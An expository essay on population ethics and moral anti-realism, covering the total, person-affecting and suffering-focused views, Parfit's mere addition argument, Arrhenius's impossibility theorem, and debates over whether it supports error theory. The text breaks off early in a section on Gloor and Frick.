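# Population ethics as a personal choice under moral anti-realism

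## Who should exist: three answers, and two ways to understand the question

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares futures in which different people, and different numbers of people, exist. Its questions arise for a couple deciding whether to have a second child and, on a much larger scale, for a government setting climate policy. Since the 1960s philosophers have proposed many ways to rank such futures, and most have treated them as rival attempts at one correct answer. Some moral anti-realists, who hold that no moral claim is true independently of people's attitudes, think instead that no ranking is the correct one. They see the leading candidates as aims a person may adopt, much like taking up a cause.

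We usually judge a choice by adding up who gains and who loses, which requires comparing how each person would fare under each option. A hospital choosing between two treatments for the same patients can make that comparison. Parents deciding whether to have a particular child, Ann, can't make it for her. If they have her, her life will go well or badly, but if they don't, there is no Ann for anything to go well or badly for.

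Many decisions have this feature. *Population axiology*, Greaves's 2017 survey of the field, mentions having another child, dividing life-saving resources between the young (who may go on to have children) and the old (who won't), preventing climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can support, and funding condom distribution in poor countries.

The list gets much longer once we account for what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Identity Problem. In *Problems of Population Theory*, McMahan (1981) explains that if a person's parents had conceived at another time, they would have had a different child. He adds that any large social policy slightly changes the daily lives of many people, and so changes when they conceive. After several generations, probably nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. If the policy leaves those later people with poor lives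 that are still worth living, none of them can complain that it made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. A morality based only on harm to victims therefore gives no grounds for objecting to the policy, although most people would say that something has gone wrong.

### Welfare levels and rankings

Comparing futures requires some measure of how lives go. A welfare level is a number for how well a life goes, taken as a whole, for the one who lives it. Above zero the life is worth living, and below zero it is worse than no life. Differences between levels must be comparable in size, so that a rise from 10 to 30 is twice as big as a rise from 10 to 20. Some views also require the zero to be meaningful. The position of zero doesn't matter when the same people exist in every possible future, because subtracting 5 from everyone's level lowers each future's total by the same amount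 and the ranking doesn't change. If the number of people varies, the subtraction lowers the total more in futures with more people, which can change the ranking.

A population axiology ranks possible populations from better to worse when the number and identity of people vary. Each population includes everyone who ever lives. A ranking does not by itself imply duties, so someone can think that a future with one more happy child is better and still deny that the parents have a duty to have the child. Greaves argues that nearly every moral theory needs such a ranking, including theories that forbid certain acts however much good they would do, because almost all plausible theories give some weight to overall good.

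An answer that works for a fixed population may not work when a choice changes how many people exist. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare and someone who wants the highest average will agree about every choice that doesn't change the number of people, because the average is the total divided by that number. They can disagree if a choice adds even one person.

### Three views

In the formulas below, $w_i(X)$ is the welfare level of person $i$ in future $X$, and each formula's output is the value of that future.

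The total view, or totalism, ranks one population above another if its sum of welfare is greater:

$$V_{\text{total}}(X) = \sum_{i \in X} w_i(X)$$

An extra life at +20 adds 20 to the sum, just as improving an existing person's life by 20 does. The best-known objection is that, for any large, very happy population, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would have a greater sum and would therefore be better. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion.

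On a person-affecting view, only the wellbeing of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, so adding a happy person does not in itself make things better. Such a view needs a rule for who counts, and Greaves distinguishes three. Presentism counts the people alive now, actualism counts everyone who does or will in fact exist, and necessitarianism counts those who exist whichever option the agent takes. This report uses the necessitarian rule. "Sure-to-exist people" are those the rule counts, and "possible people" are those whose existence depends on the decision.

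Most people who find this attractive do not want to ignore possible people entirely, because creating a child whose whole life would be agony seems plainly bad. They add the procreation asymmetry: there is strong reason not to create a miserable life but little or no reason to create a happy one. With $S$ for the set of sure-to-exist people, the combined view is

$$V_{\text{person}}(X) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i(X) + \sum_{j \in X,\; j \notin S} \min\big(0,\, w_j(X)\big)$$

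The expression $\min(0, w)$ equals the welfare level $w$ if $w$ is negative and zero otherwise, so a possible person can lower the value of a future but never raise it.

Suffering-focused views give the reduction of suffering priority over the creation of happiness. In moderate versions suffering just weighs more than happiness does. In absolute versions no amount of happiness makes up for it. The simplest absolute version counts nothing else:

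$$V_{\text{suffering}}(X) = \sum_{i \in X} \min\big(0,\, w_i(X)\big)$$

Here the same cut-off applies to everyone, whether or not they are sure to exist. The formula is crude in that it uses only whole-life numbers, which leave out the toothaches and bereavements in a life that is good on balance. A defender of the view might well want those counted, but whole-life numbers make the view easier to compare with the other two.

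### One budget, three options

The numbers in this invented example were chosen to make the views disagree. There are 1,000 existing people, 950 at a welfare level of +50 and 50 at −20. A budget can pay for only one of three projects. "Enrich" raises the 950 from +50 to +80. "Settle" creates 10,000 new people in a new place, 9,900 at +20 and 100 at −40, and leaves the existing people as they are. "Relieve" raises the 50 who are badly off from −20 to 0. The table shows what each project gains over doing nothing.

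| Project | Total view | Person-affecting view with the procreation asymmetry | Suffering removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrich | +28,500 | +28,500 | 0 |
| Settle | +194,000 | −4,000 | −4,000 |
| Relieve | +1,000 | +1,000 | +1,000 |

Enrich gives 950 people 30 points each, for a total of 28,500. Because these people already exist, the gain counts in full on both the total view and the person-affecting view. It counts for nothing on the suffering-focused view, because none of the 950 was below zero. Relieve gives 50 people 20 points each, and all 1,000 points count on all three views. In Settle, the happy settlers add 198,000 points and the miserable ones subtract 4,000. Settle is worth 194,000 on the total view, but −4,000 on the other two, which exclude the happy settlers' points. So Settle is best on the total view, Enrich on the person-affecting view, and Relieve on the suffering-focused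 view.

These people could agree on every fact about the case, including the welfare levels, the headcounts and the forecasts. More data about the settlers' lives would not resolve their disagreement unless it changed the numbers a great deal.

The example also shows how much the total view's verdict depends on the zero point. Suppose someone thinks that lives are worth living only above the level the example calls +20. Every level then drops by 20. On the total view, Enrich still gains 28,500 and Relieve still gains 1,000, because the same people exist before and after. Settle goes from a gain of 194,000 to a loss of 6,000. Critical-level theories, which several economists and philosophers have defended, include a similar adjustment by design. On these theories, the zero stays where it is, but a new person adds value only to the extent that her welfare exceeds some fixed positive level.

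The person-affecting column depends instead on the rule for who counts. Presentism gives the same results, since the people sure to exist in this case are exactly the people alive now. If we drop the asymmetry, so that possible people never count for good or ill, Settle scores 0 but still comes last. Under actualism, the ranking depends on what the agent does. If the agent chooses Settle, the settlers become actual people whose welfare counts, and Settle comes out best by a wide margin. If the agent chooses Enrich, the settlers never exist, and Enrich comes out best. Either choice looks right once made, so actualism is little help to someone still deciding between the two.

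Another possible ranking, by average welfare, would favour Enrich, which raises the average from 46.5 to 75, and would put Settle last, because the settlers lower the average to about 22. The total, person-affecting and suffering-focused views are the most useful to keep in mind because they differ on the two questions that matter most in cases like this one: whether a new happy life counts in favour of a future, and whether happiness can make up for misery.

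### From Narveson to Parfit

The modern debate grew out of an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that acts are right or wrong according to their effects on happiness. Critics said that a utilitarian must want people to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson (1967) replied in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* that this misreads the theory, because a utilitarian has a moral reason to do something only if it changes somebody's happiness. Having a happy child does not increase the child's happiness, since she was not less happy before. It may increase the parents' happiness, but that is a side effect.

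Narveson imagined a country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise sharply because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the kingdom. The average does rise, but no Fervian becomes any happier. The announcement is misleading because "Fervians" refers to one group of people before the change and a different group after it. Narveson thought that counting a happy newborn as an increase in general happiness is misleading in the same way.

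He then argued, on logical grounds, that misery is different. A duty such as "if anyone is suffering, relieve it" can be broken only if someone exists who suffers. A couple who stay childless have not failed to make their child happy, because there is no child. A couple who knowingly have a child with a painful lifelong disease bring about a situation in which the duty is broken. So there can be a duty not to have a miserable child without a matching duty to have a happy one.

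McMahan named this pair of claims "the Asymmetry" and doubted that Narveson could hold both. Narveson held that bringing someone into existence can neither benefit nor harm her. That explains why nobody owes it to a happy child to create her, but it also implies that a miserable child isn't harmed by being created. McMahan thought Narveson was relying on a requirement that there be a complainant, some actual person for whom the act was worse. Creating a miserable child produces such a person, while declining to create a happy child leaves nobody to complain. This requirement supports both halves of the asymmetry, but only if being brought into existence can be a harm, which Narveson denied.

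In 1973, Narveson wrote what became the slogan of the person-affecting side: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) calls the thought behind it "the intuition of neutrality". He thinks it is the most common intuition on the subject and says he shares it.

Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976) contrasted an "impersonal" principle, that we ought to increase happiness, with Narveson's "person-affecting" kind, on which it is better to do what affects people for the better. It added that the difficulties extend well beyond utilitarians, to most people who give any weight to a utilitarian principle. In 1984, as Greaves recounts, Parfit rejected both the total and the average view, found no satisfactory replacement, and hoped that someone would eventually discover an acceptable theory, for which he used the placeholder "Theory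 X". Much of the later literature has been a search for this theory, although theorems show that no ranking can meet certain lists of attractive conditions all at once.

### A fact to find, or an aim to adopt

The search for Theory X makes most sense on a realist reading of the question. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. If those truths include a ranking of populations, at most one of the three columns in the table gives the correct ranking, and people who rely on the other columns are mistaken. All three columns could also be wrong and some critical-level theory right.

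The other reading is nearly as old, and it begins with a remark by the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart that two philosophers understood in different ways. In a 1961 monograph, Smart asked his readers to compare a universe of one million equally happy beings with one of two million, each just as happy. He could not help preferring the larger universe, but if someone felt otherwise, he wrote, "I do not know how to argue with him."

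Narveson thought Smart was stuck because there was nothing moral to argue about. The size of the population one likes is "purely a matter of taste", he wrote, except where a larger population would be happier because of side effects such as industry and trade. Although this sounds like anti-realism, he drew the conclusion from utilitarian principles that he treated as settled. On those principles, side effects aside, population size is no more a moral matter than one's choice of candy bar. He firmly held that having a miserable child is wrong. Much later, in *Population and Having Children Now*, he had given up utilitarianism and was willing to say that the prospect of a happy life is a good reason to create it. He still left the decision to the would-be parents and their own values, as long as they did not impose significant burdens on other people.

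Smart gave a deeper explanation in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams. He repeated the two-universes passage, but this time he stated at the outset that he was assuming a theory on which a person's ultimate ethical principles depend on that person's attitudes or feelings. He therefore gave up trying to prove utilitarianism and tried instead to persuade people who already had some general benevolence. He listed total against average happiness as one of several possible disagreements in ultimate attitude, and he treated the suffering-focused position the same way. Karl Popper had suggested that people should concern themselves more with minimizing suffering than with maximizing happiness. Smart doubted that this would appeal to many as an ultimate principle, since one can argue that it favours exterminating the human race. But he allowed that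 someone might feel drawn to it strongly enough to accept the consequences, and he did not call such a person mistaken.

This report examines that reading, in which each column of the table describes an aim. Someone who picks Settle wants there to be more good lives, someone who picks Enrich wants the people who already exist to do as well as they can, and someone who picks Relieve wants misery to end. Smart had little reason to worry about such differences, because he expected the total and average views to recommend the same thing in most practical cases. The views recommend different options in the example above.

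Anti-realism, the denial of moral realism, comes in several kinds that have different implications for a sentence like "Settle is better than Enrich". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides them into non-cognitivism, error theory and a broad family it calls non-objectivism, which includes subjectivism and constructivism.

Error theory holds that moral sentences make factual claims but are never true, because the world lacks the properties they ascribe. An atheist takes a similar view of "God loves you". Under error theory, "Settle is better than Enrich" and "Enrich is better than Settle" are both untrue.

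Non-cognitivism holds that moral judgments express attitudes and do not aim at truth. A. J. Ayer thought that "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On his account, praise for Settle would only express approval.

Subjectivism, in its usual philosophical sense, is the view that moral claims report the speaker's own attitudes. "Settle is better" means roughly "I favour Settle", so it can be true when one person says it and false when another does.

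Constructivism holds that there are moral facts and that people in some sense make them. For instance, moral facts might be the principles people would agree on under fair conditions, or would reach by thinking through their own values. Similarly, it can be a fact that a diamond costs a thousand dollars, but only because people value diamonds. Most classifications count constructivism as anti-realist.

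Anti-realism does not imply that everyone is free to choose a view. Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether moral facts hold independently of what people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing this with the question of whether one answer holds for everybody. A person can consistently be both an anti-realist and an absolutist, who thinks that moral truth does not vary between individuals or groups. Suppose a constructivist could show that all reasonable people, bargaining fairly, would rule out projects like Settle. The ban would be a human product, as prices are, but nobody could opt out of it by preferring something else.

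The other kinds of anti-realism don't establish that population ethics is a personal choice either. If an error theorist says that everyone is morally permitted to pick any of the three projects, she is making a moral claim, which is untrue by her own theory. She can say only that no moral fact rules out any of them. A non-cognitivist who disapproves of Settle may disapprove just as much of other people choosing it, and his theory doesn't require him to be tolerant. Subjectivism comes closest to making the matter personal, but if a moral judgment reports an attitude the speaker already has, she must first find out what her attitude is, and could be wrong about it, before there is anything to choose.

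A realist could also believe that the moral facts do not rank futures that contain different people. David Heyd has defended a view along these lines, and Ralf Bader has defended a version that applies only to populations of different sizes. Greaves finds such views hard to accept, because they imply that a future is not worse even when adding one person turns everyone else's bliss into hell. But if one of these views were true, the choice between Settle and Enrich would be open as a matter of objective fact.

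So an anti-realist who says that a person can adopt any of the three aims without making a mistake needs a further argument. The writer Lukas Gloor, for example, starts from the premise that nothing is valuable in itself. Any such argument has to cover population ethics in particular and show why the same freedom would not extend to someone whose aim was to push the 50 people at −20 down to −40.

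## Do the impossibility theorems show that there is no correct answer?

Some philosophers think that population ethics provides evidence against moral realism. If every ranking of populations violates some attractive condition, as the impossibility theorems imply, perhaps no ranking is correct. That would give an anti-realist a simple argument that people may choose among them. The theorems go back to the mere addition argument, which needs only simple arithmetic and appears in Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

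### The mere addition argument

Consider three populations.

| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 80 | 80,000 | 80 |
| A+ | the same 1,000 at 81, and 1,000 more at 10 | 91,000 | 45.5 |
| B | the 2,000 people of A+, all at 50 | 100,000 | 50 |

In A+, everyone from A is slightly better off, and another thousand people have lives worth living. The extra people take nothing from the others, and we can imagine them living on an island that nobody from A has heard of. A+ isn't worse for anyone, so it seems better than A.

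Going from A+ to B takes 31 points from each of the first thousand people and gives 40 points to each of the second thousand, for a net gain of 9,000. B has a higher total and average than A+, and everyone in it is equally well off, so it seems better than A+. But if B is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then B must be better than A. This last step relies on "better than" being transitive, as "taller than" is. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol. So we should prefer 2,000 people at 50 to 1,000 people at 80.

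In his version, Parfit left the first thousand people at 80 and claimed only that adding the others did not make things worse, hence the name "mere addition". Raising the first thousand by a point makes the first step harder to reject.

We can now start from B, raise its 2,000 people to 51, add 2,000 more at 5, and then level everyone to 30. Levelling again increases the total, the average and equality. Further rounds take us to 8,000 people at 18, then 16,000 at 11, then 32,000 at 7. With smaller gains and people added at lower levels, we can bring everyone as close to zero as we like while the total keeps growing. This is the repugnant conclusion, and we reached it without assuming the total view.

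On the total view, each step from A to A+ to B is an improvement. On the simple suffering-focused view, the three populations are equally good, because nobody in them is below zero. On the average view, the first step makes things worse, because it lowers the average from 80 to 45.5. The person-affecting formula, applied to two populations at a time, ranks them in a circle. A+ beats A by 1,000 points, B beats A+ by 9,000, and A beats B by 30,000. This happens because the newcomers are sure to exist when the choice is between A+ and B, but not when A is one of the options.

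### Arrhenius's sixth theorem

We can respond to Parfit's argument fairly easily, either by denying that adding people is harmless or by accepting the repugnant conclusion, as some philosophers do. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that are more difficult to answer. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) shows that any ranking based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. His later theorems start from weaker conditions, which are harder to deny.

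The most discussed is his sixth. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no ranking satisfies all five of these conditions:

1. **Egalitarian Dominance.** Take two populations of the same size. If everyone in the first is equally well off, and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
2. **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A tiny benefit to one person, however badly off she is, does not outweigh everything else. Raising some large number of people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives is at least as good.
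3. **Non-Elitism.** Lowering one person's welfare slightly is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to her new level.
4. **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some amount of misery so bad that adding people with good lives, however many, is at least as good as adding that misery.
5. **Weak Quality Addition.** Whatever population we start with, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of horrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the horrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

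The numbers can be as large as anyone likes. If a million excellent lives are too few to satisfy the fifth condition, the number can be a trillion or more, as long as some number is enough.

The proof compares five populations in a ring. "Level 1", "level 2" and "level 3" are the three lowest welfare levels above zero.

| Population | Who exists | Comparison | Main condition used |
|---|---|---|---|
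| J | many excellent lives and some miserable ones | at least as good as K | General Non-Extreme Priority |
| K | fewer excellent lives, everyone else at level 3 | at least as good as L | Weak Quality Addition |
| L | a huge number of people at level 3 | better than M | Egalitarian Dominance |
| M | as many people as in L, all at level 1 or 2 | at least as good as N | Non-Elitism |
| N | the excellent lives from J and a huge number at level 1 | at least as good as J | Weak Non-Sadism |

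If we follow the comparisons all the way around the ring, J is better than J, which is impossible. Most of the proof shows that the small trade-offs in the second and third conditions add up to large ones. If it is acceptable to make one person slightly worse off for the sake of enough others, we can repeat the trade for the next person and the next level down, until everyone with an excellent life is at level 2.

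The theorem improves on Parfit's argument by using weaker assumptions. Its fifth condition rules out what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is worse than the repugnant conclusion, and the theorem does not assume that the latter is false. The total view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since it ranks 1,000 people at 80 below 1,000 people at −80 together with 200,000 people at 1 (the totals are 80,000 and 120,000). Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can still reject this ranking, for instance because she gives suffering extra weight. The theorem also replaces the assumption that adding good lives is always harmless with the weaker one that adding them is no worse than adding enough misery.

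The conflict would also remain even if we knew everyone's welfare exactly, because the proof needs only an ordering of lives from worse to better. Arrhenius contrasts this with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining individual preferences into a social ranking, where the usual remedy is to allow comparisons of welfare between people.

The proof depends on two structural assumptions. One is that "at least as good as" is transitive, which Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned. Arrhenius replies that he can restate the theorem without transitivity, in terms of what a person ought to choose, and that there is then a situation in which every available act is forbidden. The other assumption is that we can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of small steps. Moberger notes in *Impossible Ethics* (2024) that Erik Carlson rejects this assumption and thinks the conditions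 are consistent without it. Arrhenius thinks this matters little, since we could consider only a set of levels spaced as closely as we like. If Carlson is right, the theorem gives anti-realists no support. The rest of the debate assumes that the conditions are inconsistent.

### Losing confidence, or losing the facts

The theorem implies that at least one of the five conditions is false. Arrhenius concluded from this that no moral theory can be justified, it seems, because a justified theory presumably has to be consistent and our considered moral beliefs are not. His argument concerns our access to the moral facts, and it could be sound even if realism were true and we were bad at finding out which ranking is correct.

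Moberger responds by comparing two sets of inconsistent beliefs. If someone proved that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 were inconsistent, we would stop trusting our arithmetic altogether. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs cannot all be true, but we are still very reliable at judging whether a ticket will lose. The difference is that we knew all along that each belief about the lottery might be mistaken.

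He thinks the conditions in population ethics are more like the lottery beliefs. Each is a generalisation about every possible population, and one of them could turn out to be false in some strange cases while holding nearly everywhere else, much as Newtonian mechanics did. We could then keep our confidence in judgments about particular populations, such as Sweden today and Sweden during the Black Death, and in moral judgments that have nothing to do with population size.

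McMahan wrote in 2013 that problems in population ethics, more than standard worries about how strange objective values would be, seem "to pose the greatest challenge to realism in ethics". He thought it a real possibility that any complete and coherent moral theory would have intolerable implications. A realist can accept that, because if moral facts are independent of our attitudes, nothing guarantees that we will find them tolerable. McMahan's remark is most damaging to realists who also believe that careful reflection on our intuitions leads to the truth, because the impossibility theorems show that reflection alone will leave some intuition unsatisfied.

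Shelly Kagan made a different suggestion in correspondence that Temkin later published. If morality is a tool that people use for various purposes, the best version might be inconsistent. A tool only has to work, so it doesn't need the consistency that a true description of an independent reality must have. Temkin reports that neither he nor Kagan was ready to give up realism for this reason. Kagan's remark explains how an anti-realist could accept inconsistency, but it isn't a reason to become an anti-realist.

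Arrhenius has suggested something similar about non-cognitivism. If moral judgments are beliefs, an inconsistent set must contain a falsehood. If they are attitudes, inconsistency is a practical problem, because a person who holds them all wants things that cannot all be realised. Arrhenius thinks a non-cognitivist might be "justified in worrying less" about the conflict, since the populations in the theorem are so far removed from everyday life.

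Moberger finds some wishful thinking in this suggestion. The prospect of having less to worry about is no evidence that moral judgments are attitudes. The suggestion would support non-cognitivism only if we had some independent reason to think that the inconsistency is harmless, since non-cognitivism would then have made a correct prediction. He adds that much of philosophy contains inconsistencies with no practical effect. For example, thought experiments about teleportation reveal conflicts in our idea of what makes someone the same person over time, but these conflicts don't stop us from recognizing our friends. Few would conclude from this that judgments about personal identity express emotions.

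The practical conflict may also be larger than the suggestion allows. Arrhenius restates the theorem in terms of choice, and in that version a person who disapproves of violating any of its conditions can face a choice in which she disapproves of every option. Such situations are probably rare, but changing one's theory of moral language doesn't remove them.

### Cowie's argument for error theory

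Cowie (2022) gives the most developed argument from the theorem to anti-realism in *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory*. He has to explain how the falsity of one condition could mean that all moral claims are false.

Cowie considers and rejects two explanations. The first is that the conditions are among the things we know best about morality, as 1 + 1 = 2 is in mathematics. But if we turned out not to know even that 1 + 1 = 2, we would lose our mathematical knowledge, though there might still be mathematical truths. The second is that the conditions are foundations that explain other moral truths. Cowie thinks they are too specific for that role, and that if people did rest their morality on inconsistent foundations, they should try revising it before giving it up.

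Cowie's preferred explanation is that the concept of goodness is inconsistent. Nothing can be a round square because the concept is contradictory, and he suggests that the same may be true of "better". He borrows an idea from Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, who hold that certain substantive moral claims are conceptual truths, or "moral fixed points". One example is that there is something wrong with humiliating people simply for pleasure. Anyone who understands the word "wrong" can see this, and denying it would baffle competent speakers. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau proposed the idea to defend realism, but Cowie thinks that Arrhenius's conditions are fixed points too.

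With that support written in, his argument runs:

1. If anything is better than anything else, then all five of Arrhenius's conditions hold, because they are part of the concept.
2. The five conditions cannot all hold.
3. So nothing is better than anything else.
4. Moral judgments depend on this concept, so no moral judgment is true.
5. People who make moral judgments are trying to state moral truths.
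6. So everyone who makes a moral judgment is in error.

The first premise contains an "if" because inconsistent conditions can't all be true, and so can't all be conceptual truths. The conditional claim can still be a conceptual truth, because a concept can include requirements that nothing meets. For example, the concept of God includes benevolence, but it follows only that if God exists, God is benevolent. Similarly, the conditions would have to hold if anything were better than anything else.

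Cowie's argument assumes that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths and that these claims are jointly inconsistent. He is not sure that any substantive moral claims are conceptual truths. He admits that the tests for fixed points are unlikely to convince anyone who doubts the idea, because deciding whether a claim passes them usually requires already having a view on whether it is a conceptual truth. He also allows that the argument may refute only claims about which outcomes are better, not claims about which acts are right or wrong.

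The first premise is the weak one. Moberger points out that some of the conditions rule out familiar theories. Weak Quality Addition excludes the total view, and Weak Non-Sadism excludes the average view, on which adding a few miserable people can be better than adding many people whose lives are good but below average. Suppose that 1,000 people are at welfare level 80. Adding ten people at −40 lowers the average to about 78.8, while adding 1,000 people at 10 lowers it to 45. For any fixed amount of added misery, the effect on the average can be made as small as we like by starting with a large enough population.

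These implications may be good reasons to reject the two views. But a philosopher who accepts either view has not misunderstood the word "better" in the way that someone who talks about married bachelors has misunderstood "bachelor". Smart compared the total and average views for years, and his readers understood what he was comparing.

This reply seriously weakens Cowie's argument, which requires all five conditions to be part of the concept. His best example is Egalitarian Dominance, which is hard to deny. But if Weak Quality Addition is only a plausible claim that might be false, the theorem no longer shows that the concept is contradictory. We can drop that condition and still call some things better than others.

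Cowie anticipates this move and replies that a rational and sincere person may be unable to bring herself to deny any of the conditions, and that denying one may be at least as counterintuitive as accepting error theory. That is hard to believe when many people in the field already deny one. Moberger also observes that if Cowie's conclusion is right, there is nothing wrong even with torture for recreation. If we have to give something up, it seems better to give up a contested theory about moral concepts than the conviction that such torture is wrong.

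Moberger's broadest objection is that the same reasoning would undermine much of philosophy. He uses Peter van Inwagen's puzzle about free will, understood as the ability to do otherwise. Free will seems incompatible with determinism, since nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature. It also seems incompatible with indeterminism, since chance gives nobody more control. If it is incompatible with both, it doesn't exist, and without it there would seem to be no moral responsibility. Yet people are surely responsible for some of what they do. These claims are inconsistent, and each is about as compelling as Arrhenius's conditions. Philosophers argue about which one to reject, but they don't conclude that the subject rests on a broken concept.

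An error theorist could use this example to support her view, because the last claim is a moral one and she already denies that anyone is morally responsible for anything. Moberger's other examples are harder for her to deal with. The puzzles about personal identity and about when a repaired ship stops being the same ship do not involve morality, and she will probably want to keep believing in persons and ships.

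### Many consistent rankings, none of them privileged

Cowie also discusses a response that comes close to treating population ethics as a choice. For each condition, there is a set of views that gives up that condition and keeps the others. According to this response, these sets may all be equally acceptable, and none has a better claim to be true. Cowie thinks this pluralism is worse than rejecting one condition. He says pluralism is attractive when the competing theories share a core of claims that every reasonable person accepts and differ only on what the core leaves open, but here each theory contradicts part of the core.

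His objection is aimed at people who say that the competing theories are all true or equally close to the truth. Someone who adopts the total view as an aim makes no such claim. She can decide not to be guided by Weak Quality Addition without believing that it is false. She still has to accept the consequences of the total view, including a preference for some futures that contain a great deal of misery. Whether she may also be inconsistent depends on what adopting an aim commits her to.

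Even if Cowie's argument succeeded, it would be a poor reason to treat population ethics in particular as a personal choice. If nothing is better than anything else, then "Settle is better than Enrich" is untrue, but so is "it is better not to push the 50 people at −20 down to −40".

### Does everyone have the same problem?

A second paper, Cowie's *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory* (2022), uses the paradoxes more modestly. Critics usually object that error theory conflicts with ordinary moral judgment, since it implies that "the Holocaust was wrong" is not true. Cowie accepts that this counts against error theory but argues that rival theories have the same kind of problem, because the paradoxes force anyone who thinks some moral claims are true to accept some very counterintuitive ones. If the problems are similarly serious, error theory can be the better theory on other grounds,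 such as not having to explain what moral facts are or how we know about them.

This argument doesn't require the conditions to be conceptual truths. The theorem is one of several examples, alongside puzzles about runaway trolleys and about whether a long mild pain can be worse than a short severe one. Cowie illustrates the drawback by supposing that we reject Egalitarian Dominance. He claims we would then have to say that when the members of one population are all equally well off, and better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the first population is no better and may be worse.

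Kahn (2025) replies in *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory* that this gets the logic wrong. Egalitarian Dominance covers every pair of populations that fits its description, so rejecting it only means saying that it fails for at least one pair. A single unspecified exception is much easier to accept than a general reversal.

Kahn is right about the logic, but actual views in population ethics reject conditions more widely. On the total view, Weak Quality Addition fails whatever population we start with. On the simple suffering-focused view, Egalitarian Dominance fails for every pair of populations without misery, because all such populations score zero. A realist who wants a complete ranking has to adopt some view, and may then have to accept a great many exceptions to the conditions.

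Kahn's second objection is that most people have a firm opinion about the Holocaust, but few would understand one of Arrhenius's conditions on first hearing, let alone have an opinion about it. Conflicting with an abstract principle that few people have considered is therefore a less serious problem than conflicting with a conviction that nearly everyone holds. This seems correct for the conditions as Arrhenius states them, although concrete cases can provoke strong reactions too. For example, most people would probably be uneasy about choosing a future with 1,000 lives of agony over one in which everyone flourishes.

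The third objection is the most serious because it applies even if realists have to accept very implausible claims. An error theorist rejects all moral claims, including every plausible one that a realist has to reject. Cowie replies that realists also have to accept implausible claims, whereas error theorists accept no moral claims. Kahn answers that this difference is smaller than it looks. If the trolley puzzles force a realist to accept that it is permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley, an error theorist must still accept that it is not the case that pushing him is impermissible, which is about as hard to believe.

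An error theorist will protest that she isn't permitting anything, only reporting that there are no moral facts about pushing. But she could say the same about the Holocaust, and Cowie has already conceded that her position there is counterintuitive. It would be inconsistent to count counterintuitiveness against error theory in one case and ignore it in the other. So the paradoxes do not show that error theory is as intuitive as its rivals. Kahn takes no position on whether its other advantages could make up for this.

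### What each view has to give up

The theorem does show that anyone who wants a complete and consistent ranking must give up at least one of the five conditions or one of the assumptions behind the proof. The total view violates Weak Quality Addition, and the average view violates Weak Non-Sadism.

The simple suffering-focused view violates two conditions. It violates Egalitarian Dominance because it does not rank a population at welfare level 80 above an equally large one at 50. It also violates General Non-Extreme Priority, because it ranks slightly relieving one person at −40 above raising a billion people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.

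The person-affecting formula violates Egalitarian Dominance when two futures have no people in common. If one contains 1,000 people at 80 and the other contains 1,000 different people at 50, nobody is sure to exist, so both futures score zero. As the mere addition case showed, the formula's pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, so it doesn't give a single ranking.

Defenders of these views can modify them to soften some of the results. For example, someone who gives suffering priority could use happiness to break ties. This would restore Egalitarian Dominance but would not solve the problem about the person at −40. No modification can satisfy all five conditions without giving up at least one of the proof's assumptions.

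None of this shows whether one of the rankings is correct. The theorem is compatible with four of the conditions being true and the fifth false, in which case a realist who rejects the false one could have the correct ranking. It is also compatible with there being no fact about which condition to reject.

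## How population ethics becomes a choice when nothing is valuable in itself

Lukas Gloor argues, without relying on the impossibility theorems, that people may choose a population ethics. His essay *Population Ethics Without Axiology* (2022), the most detailed statement of the position, starts by criticising the order in which philosophers ask their questions. They usually ask first what is valuable in itself, such as happiness, and then whether anything else matters, such as rights or the difference between people who exist and people who might. Gloor thinks this order favours certain answers. If happiness is valuable in itself, more of it seems better wherever it occurs, and anyone who is neutral about creating happy people has to justify that neutrality.

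Gloor proposes instead that things have value only in relation to someone's interests or goals. A well in the desert is good if thirsty people can reach it, but if nobody ever comes near, it is neither good nor bad. He calls this conditional value. A person's interests include needs they may disown. An altruist who claims not to care about his own wellbeing still has an interest in it, and Gloor thinks it would be better if the altruist did well while helping others.

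People who accept this premise can still think that a flourishing civilisation in a million years is worth great effort and some risk, and that its happiness would make up for its misery. But they can't claim that everyone has to want it because flourishing is good in itself. Gloor defends the premise mainly in earlier posts, which argue against several kinds of moral realism. A reader who remains a realist can treat the rest as an account of what population ethics would look like if realism were false.

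### Promises and the creation of Adam

Gloor builds on the work of two philosophers, Johann Frick and David Heyd. In *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), Frick rejects what he calls the teleological conception of wellbeing, on which we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible. On that conception, making an existing person happier and creating a new happy person are two ways of increasing wellbeing. Frick thinks this is backwards. "Human wellbeing matters because people matter", he writes, "not vice versa."

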